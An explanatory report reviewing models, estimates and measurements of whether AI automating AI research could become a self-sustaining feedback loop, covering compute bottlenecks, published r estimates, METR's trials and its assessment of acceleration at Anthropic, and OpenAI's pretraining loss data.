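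Proving that a bottleneck prevents infinity also does little to show how fast progress could get first. With σ at 0.83, research effort could still rise 32-fold before limited computing power stopped the increase. Forethought uses such ceilings to judge which values of σ are believable. A value of 0.5 would mean that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of today's software progress. Forethought finds this implausible because such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. That seems right, though any judgment about what unlimited superintelligence could do rests on intuition.

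### What counts as an experiment?

The most important objection to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments. If an advance halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, it may also halve the amount needed to train a small test model. The company can then run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both inputs is assumed to double research effort, however poorly one input substitutes for the other. The condition for an explosion is then again that λ is greater than β.

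*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion. It points out that the substitution formula gives the output from a set of inputs at one moment, while an explosion depends on how the inputs change as ideas accumulate. The formula therefore has to be part of an equation like Jones's. Whitfill and Wu use it this way, but in their main model only labour benefits from better algorithms.

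They also consider a model in which the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest AI models. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because they improve the largest models by as much as they improve the test models. In this version poor substitution really does prevent an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. (Whitfill and Wu's data from four AI companies don't settle the matter, suggesting easy substitution in one version and almost none in the other.)

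Forethought replies that the largest models have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the preceding decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought argues that it did not. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, in which more researchers are useless without more large experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because companies also hired many more researchers over that period, which could have hidden the bottleneck's effect.

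Computing power need not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues' version of this condition adds up the strengths of the loops. If r is 0.7, the software loop alone would not produce explosive growth, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1, which is enough.

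In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. This process is broader than self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition holds computing power fixed. The economic feedback loops should also be slower, since companies have to earn the money and build the data centres. Still, proving that there is a bottleneck when computing power is fixed doesn't prove that growth will stay modest.

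### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs all have the same form. If AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, improvement is continuous, λ and β never change, and labour is the only limit on progress, then A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if r is above 1. This conditional is certain, but its conditions are assumptions about the world, and some of them are surely false.

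Economists write Jones's equation with fixed powers because this is simple and covers many kinds of growth. They have no strong reason to think that AI research follows the same formula from today's systems to ones a million times more efficient. It is especially doubtful that λ and β stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of a company's computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. During the spurt, measurements might show an r above 1.

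The modellers reply that the curve needn't fit for ever. Ord points out that even a brief fit could cover a very large range of capabilities. In the scenario where p is 1.2, A passes 100,000 halfway through the fifth year. If a physical limit then stopped all further progress, the model would have correctly predicted a 100,000-fold rise, even though it wrongly predicted that A would become infinite. It would also have explained why the rise was so fast, which an exponential curve fitted to the first year could not have done.

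This is a fair defence against critics who treat an infinite prediction as absurd. But the conclusion then depends on how far the model's valid range extends, which the equations can't determine. Von Foerster's population formula also fitted over a limited range, which ended long before the date for which it predicted an infinite population, and before the population had reached any physical limit.

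Davidson and Houlden deal with the problem by adding a ceiling. They subtract a fixed amount from r every time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, a billionfold improvement. Progress then speeds up for the first ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, and slows down for the other twenty. They acknowledge that this model of the decline is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r held steady until just before the ceiling, progress would speed up for nearly the whole billionfold improvement.

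The choice of what to measure matters even if the equation is right. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system reaches 100% reliability on one kind of task. He says the same could happen with a popular measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might still lack creativity or be slow to learn new skills.

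Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by asking only how much a 1% rise in A, acting through every loop, raises the rate of improvement at a particular time. They don't need to specify how λ, β or the role of computing power will behave over the whole course of AI progress. If the rate rises by more than 1%, progress is accelerating on its own at that time. The acceleration might stop after the next doubling, but a researcher with good enough data could find out whether it had started.

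## Estimates of whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In these models, software progress accelerates by itself only if r exceeds 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The chess estimate is the lowest and has the best data behind it, because ratings record how good the programs were each year. All the estimates are rough. For example, the range for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09.

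### Measuring research effort

The figures for vision and language models come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They counted the papers published in each field to estimate how fast research effort had grown, then compared that growth with the growth in software efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill gave several reasons to distrust the results. Counting the papers in one field misses ideas that came from another. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Adding every vision paper to the count wouldn't fix this, since many of them have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for the whole period, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

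Their second method avoids papers and looks at what OpenAI spent and whom it employed between 2022 and 2025. It uses three yearly growth rates, expressed as natural logarithms to make them easy to average:

- 1.1 for the software efficiency of language models, or about threefold a year
- 1.3 for computing power, or about 3.7-fold a year
- 0.85 for staff, or about 2.3-fold a year

Ho and Whitfill combined computing power and staff into one measure of research effort, weighting each by its share of the budget. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share shows roughly how much research would gain from a little more of it. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, which makes the computing share 59%. A fuller count gives about 75%, so they used the midpoint, 67%. Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about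 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

Labour and computing power were both growing during those years. If computing power is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles only the supply of AI labour. With a third of the weight on labour, research effort then rises by a factor of the cube root of two, or 26%. In the middle case, where labour and computing power substitute for each other neither easily nor poorly, this cuts r to a third of its value. The OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, the vision estimate to 0.42 and the language-model estimate to 0.63. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, falling from 3.21 to 1.07.

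This is the most important adjustment to these estimates, but it doesn't apply if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Then r returns to 0.96, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from it with data like these.

The OpenAI figures may also be too low because the company's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth in research effort and raise r, though it is unclear by how much, because ideas from outside the big companies often haven't been tried on the largest models and may not work on them.

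### Can researchers replace chips?

Whether to apply the discount depends partly on how well labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using over 10% more of it per employee, the two inputs are easy to swap and σ is above 1. If they use less than 10% more, σ is below 1.

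Computing power became much cheaper over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated σ was 2.58. At that value, researchers can readily replace chips, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

But the largest models were growing too. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the largest model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages did. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

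The disagreement is about what counts as an experiment, and neither result is close to 1, so a few more years of the same data probably wouldn't reconcile the two.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding model size to the calculation should have left σ unchanged. σ did change, which counts against the first version. But the second version has worse data. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

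The one-third figure is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio stayed constant, but they couldn't check whether it did.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Ho and Whitfill's r describes a future in which AI does all the research. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop was already sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities:

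1. How much software efficiency rises when research effort rises. They use a value of 1, because both had been growing about threefold a year.
2. How much research effort rises when models become more capable. They have almost no evidence for this.
3. How much more capable models become when software efficiency rises. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and use a value of 6.5. This means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

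The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They don't know the second quantity, so they work out how large it would have to be. The 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would have to double research effort to produce the next doubling, which they estimate means about 15% more research per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

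For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI coding help. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48%. The product of the three quantities is then 0.56, so the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

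Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, the threefold growth in software efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and one of the newer estimates they list is tenfold. The table shows their calculation redone with these alternatives and everything else unchanged.

| Productivity gain from AI | Strength of the loop if software efficiency grows threefold a year | If it grows tenfold a year |
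|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. It requires a productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues don't believe, and it assumes that research effort was still growing only threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort was growing faster than threefold a year, the values in the right-hand column are too high. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore looks fairly safe for the period they studied.

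The 9% is a less reliable guide to the next few points because it is an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen in a straight line from almost nothing, with the same average, the sixteenth point would be worth about 18%, which is over the threshold. If the total gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the sixteenth point would be worth about 9% on the same assumption.

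A METR experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI research labour can simply be scaled up. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each extra 1% of speed. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This is weak evidence about AI research in general, because it covers one task and the pattern comes from a single run. The experiment also shows only the effect of spending more on the same AI, and the next model may not stall at the same point.

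### Five to ten times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and gets a more pessimistic answer. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

One correction to the 0.56 gives a result close to this range. The engineers' fourfold gain applies only to their own work, and Ho and Whitfill estimated that staff account for only a third of research spending. Making that third four times as productive raises research effort by 59%, not 300%. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger to sustain itself, or about 11 times stronger if the engineers' gain is really twofold. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labour is only part of research, so they and Naam may disagree less than one would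 expect from their headline numbers.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Later evidence went against this. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Naam had warned that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate of the loop's strength is compatible with acceleration, since a loop can speed up progress for a while without being strong enough to sustain itself.

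Smith also describes a November 2026 analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but, as with computer chips, doesn't rule one out.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to how the standard model counts researchers. If only their total output matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. He finds this implausible, so his model separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces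 on those tasks.

In this model, neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1.

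The efficiency version divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07.

The capability version takes more steps, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's measure of task length, called the time horizon:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
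2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power. Only the software part counts when computing power is fixed.
3. Judging by how long people took on METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.
4. He compares the rate at which human-only work shrinks with the growth in research staff, and adjusts for how much the remaining human tasks hold up the others.

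The result is 3.45, well above 1. The third step is the weakest because Tadepalli fits the pattern to tasks that take a person over four hours, and only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times are that long. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If he fits all the tasks over one hour instead, the result drops to about 1.4. That is still above 1, which supports his argument, but extrapolating from a day's work to a research career remains a guess.

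To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency progress prevented an explosion. He rightly warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it is the share of combinations that meet both conditions in one particular model. The central estimate of 1.07 is also so close to the threshold that small choices change that share a lot. If research effort includes computing power for experiments, the growth rate of research effort rises to 1.15 and the efficiency figure falls to 0.80. If he used only the measure of efficiency progress that he trusts most, the efficiency figure would rise to 1.36.

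He also found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of input combinations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, and the fourth is 0.09. The lowest comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from innovations that help more as models get bigger. The gain that didn't depend on size was about 2.6-fold.

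This could seriously weaken the case for an explosion with fixed computing power. If most software progress consisted of learning to use bigger computers well, it might nearly stop once computers stopped getting bigger. Another explanation, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic researchers already do. Both explanations fit the historical record, because computing power was growing throughout it.

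### What the estimates assume

The estimates are easier to compare on a single scale, where 1 is the point at which the loop sustains itself.

| Estimate | Who does the research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's growth | AI does all of it | 0.96, or 0.32 with the discount for fixed computing power |
| Tadepalli | AI takes over tasks at its recent pace | 1.07 |
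| Cunningham and colleagues | People and AI, as in 2026 | 0.56 |
| Naam | People and AI, as in 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Some of the disagreement is only about timing. Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, estimates how strong the loop was in 2026, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends lead. Someone could accept that in 2026 the loop had about half the strength needed to sustain itself and still expect it to pass that threshold as AI takes over more of the work.

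The disagreement about experiments would remain even then. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, as he acknowledges. Ho and Whitfill's discount would reduce his figure of 1.07 to about 0.36, and no plausible change to his other central estimates would make up the difference. He finds that efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, but his model can show this only for the inputs he included. How much a shortage of experiments would limit AI researchers is probably at least as important.

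### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already got much of what they can from theory and from statistics on existing data. They propose running experiments instead:

- Run a randomised experiment like the one Cunningham and colleagues sketched, but vary only the researchers' computing budgets.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can learn a lot from cheap experiments, and computing power is less of a bottleneck.
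- Measure how much software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, an explosion may be less likely, although AI could also help to improve the data.

They don't expect these experiments to settle the question. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it.

One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. They preferred to study the tasks AI would have to take over and the obstacles to this, such as AI's need for huge numbers of examples or its difficulty learning on the job. That would be a good way to forecast when AI could do all the research, but it wouldn't show whether progress would then accelerate, which is what Ho and Whitfill want to find out.

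Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper ways to study the role of computing power. One is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help to show whether labour should get only a third of the weight. They would be of little use for estimating σ, because different values of σ give similar results until labour has grown many times over.

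The other suggestion is to use AI agents in place of human researchers in the randomised experiments. This seems more promising, because a company can multiply its agents by a hundred or a thousand while keeping the computing power for experiments fixed. At those ratios, the predictions of the bottleneck and no-bottleneck views are very different. The result would apply only to the agents tested, but a company could repeat the experiment with each new model.

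Efficiency progress would be easier to measure. Outsiders have few reliable figures for how much computing power went into models released since 2024, but the companies could publish them. Tadepalli would also need better data on how quickly the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls, since that determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run.

The remaining unknown is how much a more capable model improves research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues want to measure with a randomised trial. A trial comparing two models one point apart would probably fail, because it would need to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain in work whose results vary enormously from project to project. Comparing models five points apart would be easier, because the better model would make research about 54% more productive at 9% per point and about 100% more productive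 at 15%.

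## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI helps the people who build it. Researchers have tried to measure this in three ways. They ask staff how much faster they work with AI, or count the code staff produce. They run trials that compare work done with and without AI. They also track how quickly a company's models improve, then try to estimate how much of any change AI caused.

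### Staff reports and code counts

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. METR warned in July that it is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of code. An engineer who tries eight versions of an idea instead of one writes eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

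Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out in an analysis of Anthropic's figure that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much more code people can produce, however fast AI writes it. One reader calculated that if coding used to take half of everyone's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, total output can at most double. By the same logic, output could rise eightfold only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time.

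That seems too high for a research company, so Anthropic's engineers are probably writing more code for each hour of other work. If so, some of the extra code is likely to be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's analysis said that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often.

As a rough illustration, suppose that code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the middle case of the bottleneck models. Eight times as much code, with no increase in other work, would then produce about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight). If the extra code is worthless, research does not increase. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

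A different problem with staff reports is that the answer depends on the question. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median technical worker said AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people can save a lot of time on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

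Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The company's documentation for its model Mythos Preview puts the gain at about four times, and 4 of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the software around it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to about 12 times for the best internal model by October 2026. But that number comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

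Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that AI was not close to automating research. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence.

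### Controlled trials

The best reason to distrust these reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

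So a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI, and the programmers thought it had taken about 80. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about later AI, because the tools were those of early 2025, and few people know a project as well as these programmers knew theirs. The misjudgement is more important, because these were skilled people assessing their own work soon after doing it, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. The workers in METR's later survey were remembering the same period when they reported a gain of 1.3 times. They did different jobs, so they may have been right, but the trial gives us little reason to trust their memories.

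METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but in February 2026 it reported that the new data were unreliable. The main reason was that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't measure time properly when someone had several AI agents working at once.

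The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI makes half of programmers twice as fast and the other half 10% faster, and everyone in the first group refuses to give it up. The trial would find a gain of 10%, when the true average is 55%. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026. This judgement was sensible, but it relied on the kind of self-report that the first trial had discredited.

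Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast people complete tasks, and a large gain in task speed can still mean a small gain in overall progress. Measuring overall progress requires looking at the models a company produces.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff carried it out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their scores.

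Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from roughly 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most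 of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what we can learn from the benchmarks.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It also matters whether progress became faster or made a single jump, because a lasting increase in the rate would add much more capability over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. METR included unreleased models and dated each one from the day most employees could use it. The extra models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made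 a lasting change more plausible. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

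The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because the coding took too long, and that they tested far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

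The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may instead have begun to improve faster because the company got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

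The first half of this argument has good support. Epoch AI found that the best score in the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three measures better than any accelerating curve Epoch AI tried.

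METR and nostalgebraist can agree about late 2025, but they disagree about why Anthropic was still progressing quickly a year later. METR gave most of the credit to AI, for reasons that Anthropic removed from the published version. OpenAI's experience shows that a new training method can also speed up progress for a long time.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged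 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders can see that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, because the change shows up in the ordinary Epoch index, which uses public models. But the redactions prevent them from checking the two findings that bear most on an intelligence explosion. The first is how much of the change AI caused. The second is METR's finding, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

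For these, readers rely on METR's testimony. They have good reason to take it seriously, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. They also have reason for caution, because METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future studies and says that criticising redactions could affect its access. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

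METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest, careful team might have read it differently. Suppose a reader thinks that AI and reinforcement learning are equally likely to be the main cause, and that METR would name AI 80% of the time if AI was the main cause and 40% of the time if it wasn't. Learning that METR named AI should then raise her probability that AI was the main cause from 50% to 67%. If she saw the evidence herself, her probability might rise to 95% or fall below 50%.

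The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but someone who read only that version could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

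METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released more of its internal data than Anthropic did. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A model with a perplexity of three is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures.

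In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's models would improve as much in about five months as they would have in three years at the old rate.

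Much of that ratio comes from how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it released around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, human researchers did most of the research, and its results arrived together. This explains a sudden drop in loss well, and if it is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly again.

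The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact.

A further puzzle is that there was no matching speed-up in two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and the MCI index from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing a longer output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and that pretraining loss does not capture this.

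In 2024, capability rose while loss stayed roughly the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

OpenAI had proposed that companies agree on limits to how low the loss may go before they can show that their safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He said that loss misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could game it. He also argued that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement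 learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could find better ways to train while they waited at the limit.

Only the first of these objections affects the use of loss as evidence. A falling loss shows that pretraining is improving, but AI progress may continue even when loss is flat. Loss also doesn't show whether AI or people did the research.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

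If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more training compute, and only the software part has accelerated. Software progress must therefore have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If software and computing power used to add one unit each per year, doubling the total to four while computing power still adds one requires three units from software.) She widens the range to 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
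2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary increase may be about 10 times.

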